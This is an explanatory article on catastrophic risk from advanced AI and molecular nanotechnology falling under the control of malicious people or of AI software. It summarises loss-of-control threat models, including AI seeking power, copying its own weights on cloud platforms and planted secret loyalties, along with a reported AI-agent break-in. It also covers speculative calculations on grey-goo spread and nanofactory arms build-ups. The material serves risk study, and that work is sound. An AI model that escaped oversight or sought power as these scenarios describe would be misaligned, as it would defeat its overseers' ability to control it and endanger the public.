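# Advanced AI and nanotechnology under the control of malicious people or of AI software

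## What the scenario says and the terms it uses

One scenario in the study of catastrophic risk is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or advanced nanotechnology comes under the control of malicious people, or of AI software that nobody directs. Some machines built with these technologies would give whoever controls them the means to kill or rule very large numbers of people. The worry goes back at least to 1986, when the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The nanotechnology part of the scenario is still mostly theoretical, but real events related to the AI part have occurred, including the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

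The scenario has two forms. In the first, people who intend harm gain control of the technology. For example, a terrorist group steals a powerful AI model, or a dictator orders a factory to make weapons. In the second, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm, AI software comes to direct machines, other software or whole institutions in ways its operators did not want, and they cannot regain control of it.

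The worst outcome of either is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticize writers on both sides of the debate for switching between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential", and propose keeping "existential" for extinction. The wider meaning suits this subject better, since people might survive under a permanent tyranny. But the criticism is fair, because a disaster that kills a million people is a catastrophe without being close to ending humanity.

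### Misuse and loss of control

Most current writers use "misuse" or "malicious use" for harm that people intend. "Loss of control" is the usual term when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, notes that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit focused on these two risks. Some authors define loss of control more strictly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The report also leaves out "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own influence declines.

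*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a fuller classification, with four sources of danger. Malicious use is the intentional source, and rogue AI, the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than people, is the internal one. The other two are the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, and organisational risk, which means accidents inside complicated institutions, including the leak or theft of a model. The last two matter to the present scenario mostly because they make it easier for a criminal to obtain a system or for a system to escape its operators' control.

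*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also sorts risks into four groups: misuse, misalignment (AI whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend), mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because a thief or a deceptive program can adapt to tests. Where there is no such adversary, ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, already cuts accidents drastically.

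Writers discuss malicious people and errant AI software together because both raise the question of what happens when great power is no longer under accountable control. Less obviously, both dangers also depend on whether the AI obeys. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI better than people at virtually all intellectual work. If AGI pursues goals its makers did not intend, it may take power for itself. An owner could also use AGI to establish a dictatorship, but only if it faithfully followed the owner's instructions.

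Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not call this an inescapable dilemma. They think some ways of aligning AI would not make misuse easier, though they judge that many current techniques plausibly do. To address the remaining risk, they propose technical controls and especially good governance. If they are right, the probabilities of the two forms are linked, because progress in making AI obedient would to some extent raise the risk from tyrants.

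A few cases belong to both forms. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe people should have less control. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents as malicious use. In that case a person intends the release, but the later harm comes from software that even that person may be unable to stop.

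### Nanotechnology, ordinary and hypothetical

Most nanotechnology is unrelated to this scenario. The word covers fine particles, thin coatings and the smallest features on computer chips, all of them materials or structures on the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). The scenario involves molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, which is a proposed way of making objects by placing molecules where a program directs. Wikipedia's *Molecular nanotechnology* makes the same distinction between machines at the molecular scale and nanoscale materials.

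People often describe the proposal as building "atom by atom". According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into the field, Drexler considers this a popular simplification that is technically inaccurate. He proposes the programmable positioning of reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, so that they react at a chosen spot. He denies that this amounts to a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

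An assembler, in Drexler's sense, is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, whether a machine or an organism such as a bacterium. An assembler need not be a replicator, though some designs would be. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses one such design with about 204 million atoms, all but sixty of them carbon or hydrogen, that would catalyse the manufacture of its own structure, but only in a very specialised environment. A machine that can copy itself only in a tank of prepared chemicals is a means of production, but one that could do so using leaves and soil would raise the prospect of grey goo, the scenario in which self-copying nanomachines consume living matter across the Earth.

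A nanofactory is a hypothetical factory that does molecular manufacturing. A single nanoscale fabricator cannot make anything large enough to hold, so *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a factory that combines many fabricators and joins the small parts they make into larger ones. Phoenix argues that this factory should be able to duplicate itself. Nanofactories could therefore multiply, but only where someone ran them, because they could not function on their own in the wild. The danger depends on who operates a nanofactory and what they use it to make.

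### Models, weights and the ways control can pass

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running programs. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping to cause harm.

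An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. This benefits researchers and poorer organisations. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a published model can't be recalled, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it without anyone monitoring them.

A model's weights are only numbers, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Unlike the owner of stolen uranium, the model's owner loses nothing from the stock and may not notice that someone else now has the same capabilities. A nanofactory that can build other nanofactories would be partly similar, because a thief who stole one could use it to make more.

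Malicious people or AI software can gain control in at least six ways. An outsider can steal a system by copying the weights or taking the machine. Open release can have the same effect without a crime, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it takes only one group. If twenty groups hold a dangerous system and nineteen think it unwise to publish, the twentieth can still publish it. In a hijacking, the system stays where it was, but an outsider gives the orders. An insider, such as an employee or executive, can abuse existing access and might even build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in the AI system to serve one person or group. An unscrupulous ruler may simply use his legal right to command the system, and staff who follow procedure will obey him. The software may also act without anyone's authorization. Locks and secrecy help against thieves and hijackers but do little against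 a lawful ruler, and secrecy may well help an insider.

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for unsanctioned action by an AI system. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. The same model is less of a concern when it answers customers' questions than when it has permissions on a cloud-computing platform, where it might obtain more machines or copy its own weights.

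### Four links and how to multiply them

For a disaster to happen, the technology must exist, people or AI software must gain control of it, they must cause harm, whether or not they intend to, and the defences must fail. Hadshar breaks the case about power-seeking AI into similar premises: systems become capable enough, some develop goals that conflict with human ones, some of those systems seek power, and humanity ends up permanently disempowered.

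The words "or bring it about anyway" are meant mainly to cover software. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Its training had produced a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in that place. This error does not resemble malice, and showing how such errors could lead to catastrophe requires a further argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. The argument is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to seek them.

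One critic, Sharadin, answers that a moderate amount of power may serve a goal as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that more power is always useful for an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure. They assume the system's superiority, so their reply depends heavily on the link about what technology exists, even though it looks like an argument about motives.

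Probabilities along such a chain multiply, provided each is conditional, which means that one works it out on the assumption that all the earlier links have held:

P(disaster) = P(technology exists) × P(control passes, given that) × P(harmful aim or tendency, given both) × P(defences fail, given all three)

In a made-up example, there is a 50% chance that someone builds a certain machine by a given date. If someone does, there is a 20% chance that an outsider takes it from its guardian. If that happens, there is a 10% chance that the outsider wants to commit mass killing, and if he does, a 40% chance that the defences fail. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 1 in 250.

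Now suppose the 40% was an average over all possible guardians, half of them careful and half careless. A careful guardian has a 2% chance of losing the machine, and the defences around him have a 10% chance of failing. For a careless guardian, the chances are 38% and 70%. The averages are still 20% and 40%. But 19 of every 20 thefts happen to careless guardians, whose defences are also poor, so the chance that defences fail *given a theft* is 67%, and the answer rises to about one in 150. Multiplying the averages gave too low an answer because carelessness makes both theft and failed defences more likely.

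Correlation can also make the original product too high. If 10% of would-be thieves want mass killing but they are also the least skilled thieves, then fewer than 10% of the successful thieves want it. Separately, considering only one route at a time can understate the total risk. Six independent ways of losing control, each with a 5% chance, give about a 26% chance that at least one happens.

### What exists in December 2026

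No nanofactory exists. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, an anniversary article on Drexler's book, Ventura (2026) still calls it a long-term goal. Researchers in the Nanofactory Collaboration had the same long-term goal and hoped to build one out of diamond-like parts.

Laboratories can place molecules a few at a time. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. The team used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to transfer pairs of carbon atoms one pair at a time onto chosen sites on a silicon surface, at four degrees above absolute zero. One pattern, an X, contained nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Another build placed eight carbon atoms in four steps. Each step succeeded between 84% and 97% of the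 time when the previous one had worked, which gives a success rate of about 70% for the whole sequence. Freitas and Merkle, who co-wrote the paper, also have an assembler of 204 million atoms that exists only as a design. Building it would take much more progress, and the difference in size doesn't indicate how quickly that could happen.

AI has begun to take part in this kind of work. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, 2026) describes an AI system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules. *Будущее уже наступило?* (Dexter, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports on a "nanofabricator" with which AI can assemble matter one atom at a time. The autonomous "materials factories" meant to develop from it are still only planned.

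AI is much further along. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, partly because agents could not yet work on their own for long. Their evidence dated from before December 2025. At that time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of task they could manage had been doubling every seven months. If that pace held, the length would have more than tripled by December 2026, and the February judgement was based partly on that length being short.

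## Drexler's warning about replicators and AI in the hands of states

Drexler set out his warning in "Engines of Destruction", chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*. In 1986 nobody had an assembler, or an AI that could do an engineer's job, so he argued from what such machines could do in principle. He discussed the machines first, then the governments that might own them.

Living cells build with a limited set of molecular parts. Drexler argued that assemblers could build whatever cells can and much more, so replicators made this way could eventually outcompete living things, just as the first transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines because they had better components. Artificial plants might crowd out real ones even if their leaves were no more efficient than a solar cell. Tough artificial bacteria that could feed on almost anything might spread on the wind like pollen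 and turn the biosphere to dust in days. Drexler concluded from this "grey goo" scenario that people must not let certain kinds of accident with assemblers happen.

Drexler made a similar case about AI. Machines that think faster than brains, and work together as people do, could outthink whole societies. Because knowledge and power each help in gaining the other, AI systems might accumulate enough of both to displace humanity. Drexler said this would depend on the systems' natures and goals, and he did not try to show that harmful goals were likely. The argument from instrumental convergence is an attempt to fill that gap.

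Drexler then warned readers not to let the novelty of these threats blind them to a "more traditional danger", that states would wield the machines. His military argument depends on design-ahead, the practice of designing a product before anyone has the tools to make it. Engineers normally can't get far this way because they have to make and test new parts. But atoms are standard parts with well-understood properties, so a government could have files full of weapon designs ready for the first working assembler. The breakthrough would be sudden, because that assembler would copy itself and within days there would be enough assemblers to start on the stored designs. AI would shorten the wait further by doing much of the engineering, and AI that could build better AI would bring a separate jump in capability.

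Drexler thought these technologies would suit a police state better than nuclear weapons do, because bombs can only destroy. Assemblers could fill people's surroundings with tiny listening devices, and software that understood speech could monitor everyone without the state having to employ half the population as listeners. Such software now exists, but the tiny listening devices do not. Snodin (2021), in *Nanotechnology*, still lists extremely powerful surveillance and highly destructive weapons as possible results of mature nanotechnology.

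Drexler warned that a state with assemblers and AI would not need to control its people, because it could discard them. Most people matter to a state as workers, future workers or parents of workers. Assemblers could make and grow things in their place, and AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. For a democracy, Drexler wrote, this might only mean that the government no longer needed people as bureaucrats and taxpayers. But a totalitarian state keeps its subjects because it uses them, and in the twentieth century such states killed millions of their own citizens even while needing their labour.

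This argument shows that a restraint on rulers would disappear, but not that they would want to kill people who had become useless to them. The same machines would make those people very cheap to keep alive. Still, the loss of the restraint is serious, because a ruler who needs no workers or soldiers has little to fear from a strike or a mutiny. "How a small group could use AI to seize a state" covers the version of this problem that involves present-day AI.

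Drexler's technical remedies included assemblers with limited abilities and sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. These would protect against accidents and thieves but not against the government that owned the laboratory. He concluded that letting an oppressive state take the lead would be too dangerous, which also gives everyone else a reason to race for it.

### Why automated arsenals might be unstable

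Eleven years later Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, developed the military part of the argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). *The AGI Revolution*, an article on the security news site Red Hot Cyber, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to this paper. Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used almost anywhere in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that it need not be conscious.

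Gubrud argued that people, more than materials, had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being forced into senseless wars. An army and arms industry run entirely by AI would not have these limits. It could potentially also copy itself, though slowly, because a fully automated industry can build more automated factories out of ordinary machinery. He therefore thought that AI alone might lead to the same dangers even if assemblers proved unworkable. This is probably the most important part of his paper today, because AI has advanced so much further than molecular manufacturing.

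Strategists distinguish between two kinds of instability. An arms race is unstable if building faster than a rival brings a large advantage, because neither side can then safely hold back. A crisis is unstable if striking first brings a large advantage, because fear of being second can then start a war that neither side wanted. Gubrud expected both kinds. If weapons factories double in number every generation, a country that starts one generation late faces a rival twice as strong, and one that starts three generations late faces a rival eight times as strong. The rivals' machines would also mingle in the oceans and in orbit, where no border keeps them apart. As the machines multiplied, they would be closer to one another, and the victim of a coordinated attack would have less time to respond.

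Gubrud's precedent was the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis, during which missiles cut warning times to minutes. He thought a few more accidents or bad decisions in that crisis would have led to nuclear war.

### From grey goo to factory-made weapons

Drexler later ranked the dangers differently. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that runaway replication could come only from a deliberate and difficult engineering effort, and that the main concern should be deliberate abuse of the technology.

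They argue that an accident is unlikely because a free-living replicator would have to survive outdoors, move about, find raw materials, convert them into chemicals and energy, and carry a computer holding its complete design. A nanofactory needs almost none of this, because people supply it with power and prepared chemicals. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the organisation Drexler co-founded, compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) regretted that he had not described desktop factories sooner. People might then have pictured a bulky box with a fan and rubber feet, as mobile as a printer, rather than a swarm.

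The argument covers nanofactories but not a laboratory that sets out to build a free-living replicator, so Phoenix and Drexler also wanted a ban on building such replicators.

A weapon can be more dangerous if it cannot copy itself, because a replicator has to spend time feeding and carry its own chemical plant and blueprint, which take up room that could be used for fuel or guidance. A factory-made weapon can devote all its mass to its purpose. Its owner also decides how many are made, where they go and when they stop, whereas a replicator might consume its owner's country, a risk no general would want. Gubrud had made a similar objection to self-spreading germs, which he thought dangerous to their makers and useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, grey goo has essentially no military or commercial value. Governments would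 be far more likely to pay for factory-made weapons, which would also be easier to build. Exponential growth remains part of the danger, but it happens within the arms industry, where someone directs it.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Phoenix and Mike Treder, his colleague at the Center, tried to put a lower bound on the harm. They thought it plausible that a briefcase of such weapons could kill a large percentage of an unprotected crowd in a stadium, though nobody seemed to have published a detailed study of the weapons. They expected software to take up most of the development effort, because adding a motor to a design is easy but controlling it in the real world is much harder. AI that could write the control software would therefore remove what they saw as the likely bottleneck.

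Grey goo remained on the list. Phoenix and Treder say that irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects or blackmailers might one day make it. "Freitas's calculation of how fast replicators could spread" deals with the speed of such an outbreak.

### A billion factories in a month

The fear of factory-made weapons depends heavily on how fast the factories could multiply. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), a charity evaluator's notes, gives Phoenix's standard illustration, in which each factory copies itself once a day and the total reaches about a billion after a month. Starting from one factory, daily doubling produces 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, after thirty days, provided every factory gets all the materials, power and space it needs.

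Phoenix's own 2003 design can be used to test that assumption. The factory he described weighs about 9.4 kilograms and makes four kilograms of product in roughly three hours. By his estimate it could copy itself in three or four such cycles, so one day per copy is, if anything, cautious. But it uses about 140 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of product, or about 1,300 for a complete copy. On the thirtieth day the factories would have to make 537 million copies, which would take about 700 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly eight times the world's daily electricity generation. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Phoenix and Treder use a later estimate of 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which would raise the requirement to nearly twelve times daily generation.

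Feedstock would run short at a similar point, because those copies would weigh about five million tonnes. Phoenix and Treder expected the raw material to be a simple bulk chemical that costs about as much as acetylene or ammonia, and the world makes only about half a million tonnes of ammonia a day. Carbon is plentiful, but the number of chemical plants limits how much feedstock can be made.

Suppose a government could devote 1% of the world's electricity, slightly more than Britain generates, to building factories. Their number could double daily until about the twentieth day, when it would reach a million. After that, the power supply would allow only about 650,000 new factories a day, for a total of around 7.5 million on day thirty, less than 1% of Phoenix's figure. In practice nobody would build that many, because there would be no electricity left to run them. If used to make products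 instead, the same electricity would support some 6,000 tonnes a day, which would still be enough advanced weaponry to transform a war.

Phoenix and Treder's answer to the shortage was that nanofactories could build their own solar collectors and chemical plants. They suggested that a factory and everything it needs might double in "as little as a few days", though they called this speculation in the absence of detailed designs. If each doubling took three days, one factory would become 1,024 in a month and about a billion in three months.

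Even a doubling time of three days would require very light solar collectors. Running one factory at full speed takes about 200 kilowatts, or about 5,000 square metres of collectors in typical sunlight at 20% efficiency. The factory would need five months to make them if they weighed a kilogram per square metre, but under two days if they weighed ten grams per square metre. The doubling time therefore depends far more on the weight of the collectors than on the speed of the factory.

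None of this could begin until the first full-sized factory was built. Phoenix calculated that getting there from a single working assembler would take at least 40 days, even if every design along the way worked the first time. That condition would be hard to meet with design-ahead, because engineers would have had no chance to test the designs.

Distribution is harder for an army than for a smuggler. Every full-sized nanofactory needs cooling and as much power as about 160 average American homes, and the army has to carry the products to the front. But people can send blueprints as computer files, and Phoenix and Treder thought a small "starter" nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum.

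The same limits shrink the advantage of a head start over time. If two countries have equal power supplies and one begins five days before the other, the leader has 32 times as many factories while both are doubling daily. Once both have reached the limit of their electricity, the ratio falls quickly, and by the leader's thirtieth day it is about 1.75 to one. A lead of a few days thus brings a large advantage for two or three weeks and a modest one afterwards. This weakens the idea that the first country to start would dominate permanently, but it also gives the leader a strong reason to attack before its advantage shrinks.

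### From production to conquest

A country with more weapons than its rivals still has to overcome their nuclear deterrents. Gubrud described several ways nanotechnology might erode them, including mass-produced interceptors, deep shelters for whole populations and tiny devices that would sabotage missiles before launch. But he noted that such a defence must be nearly perfect. If it stopped 99% of a thousand warheads, ten would still arrive. A threatened country could also hide its weapons better or build more of them. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and Gubrud thought the United States could produce hundreds of thousands with conventional technology alone. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined.

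Phoenix and Treder were more pessimistic about deterrence. They argued that the Cold War had two main players whose nuclear programmes were slow, expensive and fairly easy to track, while many countries could join a nanotechnology race cheaply and in secret. They also expected countries that could make everything at home to trade less, and so lose a motive for keeping the peace. Treder's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) gives the example of China, where he feared violent turmoil if foreigners stopped buying its manufactured goods. These are good reasons to expect more crises, but they do not show that an attacker could escape nuclear retaliation, because the old arsenals would still exist.

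The authors also disagreed about rival builders. Gubrud thought a crash programme would give a country a lead of a few years at most, since the research was already spread around the world and each extra year would cost much more than the last. He thought it implausible that any nation would gain a large advantage over all the others, but he still expected an arms race because each country would fear that another might gain one.

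In *Global Catastrophic Risks* Phoenix and Treder answered that even a few months might be decisive, and they added an argument about pre-emption. If every government planned to attack any rival that came close to building a nanofactory, then the first to succeed would know it was first, because otherwise somebody would already have attacked it. It would then have a strong reason to strike at once. The argument works only if governments hold such a policy and can detect one another's progress, but Phoenix and Treder had themselves said that the technology would be easy to hide. A secret rival might exist, in which case the attacker would be wrong to think it was first. Phoenix and Treder also recognized that if the whole argument for instability is wrong but governments find it plausible, it could provoke the predicted attacks.

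Conquest usually also means holding territory, which factories cannot do. Phoenix and Treder proposed robot soldiers, partly autonomous or remotely operated by humans, which would let a country occupy land without risking its own troops. They conceded, however, that even powerful governments find it hard to prevent local conflicts. Occupation mostly requires telling civilians from fighters and getting people to cooperate, so more robots would help only if their software could make such judgements or the occupier had enough operators. To infer stable rule from rapid production, one must therefore also assume advanced AI, as Drexler's chapter implied. A conqueror who wanted the land but had no use for its inhabitants would face a much easier task.

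Rapid production alone is therefore a much stronger reason to expect arms races and short, dangerous leads than to expect world conquest. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) weighed the technology's likely effects on society and also found some positive military effects.

### The case for international regulation

In the conference abstract *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix concluded that the dangers were great enough that "some form of international regulation may be required". In their chapter, they argued that a fully automated nanofactory could make any weapon in its files for a user with no skill in making weapons. Very many people might therefore acquire the means of mass killing, and the chance that at least one powerful actor would be insane was "not small". They also argued that countries acting alone might be unable to stop an arms race,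 since each would see restraint as unilateral disarmament.

Their closest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They also suggested an open research organisation that would develop defences and share them with everybody. For civilian use, Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, had proposed factories under central control, and they later also proposed supplying the public with ready-made microscopic blocks without dangerous functions. According to GiveWell's 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler also thought designers could restrict factories to a range of products that excluded weapons. Any such restriction would have to withstand an owner determined to bypass it, and a government that built its own factories could leave it out.

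Verification is an obvious difficulty, because a nanofactory small enough to smuggle would pose much the same problem for inspectors as a biological laboratory. In another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain that inspectors have had more success with nuclear technology than with biology because making bomb material takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, while biological work can be done in small laboratories almost anywhere. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union kept up a sophisticated weapons programme long after signing it. Negotiators spent ten years on verification measures before the United States withdrew its support in 2001.

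But a large build-up would be easier to see. The build-up in the example above would use a medium-sized country's entire electricity supply and give off a corresponding amount of heat. Gubrud believed that the mass of weapons was the most threatening part of an arms race, and that nations could verify a promise not to build up such a mass if they let one another monitor their territory. A treaty might therefore restrain armies but fail to stop a terrorist with one factory. Gubrud also thought that political support for arms control comes mainly from public anxiety about war, which is lowest in peacetime, when an agreement would be easiest to reach.

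A regulator strong enough to keep nanofactories from every government would itself hold enormous power, and Phoenix and Treder counted oppressive global government among the technology's greatest dangers. They admitted that trying to prevent either war or dictatorship might lead to the other. Bad rules could also provoke a backlash, and the world would have little experience of defending itself. The Lifeboat Foundation, which campaigns on existential risks, objects that restrictions would hurt the world's poorest people, who have the most to gain from cheap goods.

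Regulation may also be premature. GiveWell doubted that policy research would achieve much before scientists agreed on whether the technology was feasible, a question that "The dispute over whether molecular manufacturing can be built" examines. Phoenix and Treder thought in 2008 that the technology might arrive before 2020 if somebody began spending $100 million to $1 billion on it around 2010. Nobody is known to have done so, and in 2014 Phoenix estimated annual spending at about $1 million. The Foresight Guidelines already offered a voluntary alternative to regulation. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts that they grew out of workshops and were formalized in 1999 and 2000. Such guidelines can help well-meaning researchers avoid accidents, but they do little to restrain a government that wants weapons.

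By 2014 Phoenix had reversed his view of the safest way to develop the technology. He told GiveWell that a public community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government programme, because progress would be gradual, the work would have no military component and any one country would be less likely to get far ahead. Such public development would reduce the danger of a sudden breakthrough by a state, which had worried Drexler in 1986, but it would also give the tools to more people, including any who wanted to use them for mass killing.

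## Freitas's calculation of how fast replicators could spread

Drexler gave no calculation to support his warning that artificial bacteria could turn the biosphere to dust in days. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, published the first quantitative study, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, in April 2000. Freitas (2000) considered an accident highly unlikely, so his calculations are most useful for judging how severe a deliberate release of grey goo would be, including how fast it could spread and whether anyone could stop it. Drexler and Phoenix later worried more about weapons that cannot copy themselves. The section "The dispute over whether molecular manufacturing can be built" discusses whether self-copying machines like grey goo can exist at all.

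### From one machine to the whole biosphere

Freitas assumed that the smallest replicator able to feed on living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh about one gigadalton (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms), roughly as much as the smallest cells that can live independently. He estimated that it would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest-growing bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, and they can digest only certain kinds of food.

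To estimate how much material replicators could consume, Freitas started with the carbon in all living things, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Carbon makes up about 23% of their weight, so the Earth's total biomass is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Replicators built mostly of carbon could reach a combined mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms before the carbon ran out.

If every machine copies itself once every 100 seconds, the total mass after t seconds is:

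M = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg × 2^(t/100)

To reach 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, the mass must grow by a factor of 7 × 10³², which takes 109 doublings, or about 10,900 seconds. Freitas's own equation gives slightly faster growth, because he assumed that each part of an unfinished machine starts work as soon as that part is complete. The mass then grows by a factor of 2.72 every 100 seconds, and the whole process takes about 7,600 seconds. The two results are about three hours and two hours, and Freitas's conclusion, "as few as ~10⁴ seconds", is a round figure for either.

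There would be little to see for most of that time. After 60 doublings, or 100 minutes, all the machines together would weigh about two kilograms. They would need only another 82 minutes to use up the carbon in every living thing.

This calculation leaves out travel time. Machines drifting on a wind of ten metres a second would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. Freitas calculated that they would need only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced starting points. The figure of two to three hours therefore applies only to an attack in which somebody has already spread the machines around the world.

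Shortages could also slow replicators down. The early designs that Freitas examined used much more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it might make copying take up to 41 times as long, or five days instead of three hours. A better design might need less sulphur, so Freitas looked for a limit that would be harder to avoid.

### The limit set by waste heat

Building a machine out of biomass gives off heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram, which was for chemistry not specially designed to save energy. At that rate, converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of biomass would release 5 × 10²³ joules. If this happened in 10,000 seconds, the heat would be nearly 300 times as intense as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and it would burn the biomass before the replicators could use it.

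The Earth can shed extra heat only by warming up and radiating more into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Freitas used a simplified Earth with no greenhouse effect, which sunlight alone keeps at 281 kelvin (8°C). If it warmed to 285 kelvin, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ more watts, roughly 500 times the power humanity uses. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20. He chose a rise of four degrees because he thought climatologists would notice it immediately. Replicators that spread faster would warm the Earth more and so be detected sooner.

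The table gives his minimum times for the last doubling, when most of the conversion takes place, at three temperatures and three energy costs.

| Warming allowed | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

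Freitas's own figures suggest that 20 months is too long. Elsewhere in the paper he estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. Machines powered by biomass cannot release more heat than burning it would, so his budget of 5 × 10²³ joules is about five times too large. Sunlight could supply more energy, but using it would add no heat, because it already warms the Earth. The error probably arose because Drexler's 100 megajoules applied to each kilogram of finished machine, and less than a quarter of the biomass would become machines. With the smaller total, four degrees of warming would allow complete conversion in about four months.

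Replicators could also spread slowly enough to avoid triggering any thermal alarm, but that would take many years, and plants would grow back in the meantime. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year just to outpace the regrowth.

### The objections of May 2000

The cryptographer Hal Finney soon criticized the paper on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts. He welcomed its numbers but disagreed with its reassuring conclusion. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumed that the machines would try to eat the biosphere without anyone noticing. People would notice the loss of New York regardless of the global temperature, he argued. He also argued that a designer who wanted to avoid detection would try to save energy. At an energy use of 10 megajoules per kilogram, a faster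 scenario that Freitas had put at seven months would take about three weeks.

Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, answered the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury 2000). He agreed about the 20 months but said that the purpose had been to define limits. He defended the energy figure more firmly, arguing that molecules in cells mostly drift into place, which is slow but produces little heat, whereas a fast machine has to drive them there. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient.

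That is a reasonable forecast for early machines, but a limit meant to reassure people has to hold for the best machine an attacker might build. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), a writer on the risks of AI, made a similar point about another of Freitas's assumptions, that a single radiation strike would disable an airborne replicator. He observed that this assumption is cautious for proving that a machine could work, but "extremely non-conservative" for estimating how fast it could multiply.

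Finney raised his most serious objection in a second message, on 14 May. If attackers first spread replicators over billions or trillions of places, and all of them then started to multiply, no single place would need to become conspicuously hot. On Freitas's figures, the machines could convert about 0.0001% of the biomass before they gave off enough heat to warm the Earth by four degrees. Their heat output would then have to grow about seventyfold to heat the surface to the boiling point of water, which would take six or seven doublings, or ten to twelve minutes. With less rounding, the factor is nearer 37 and the time under nine minutes.

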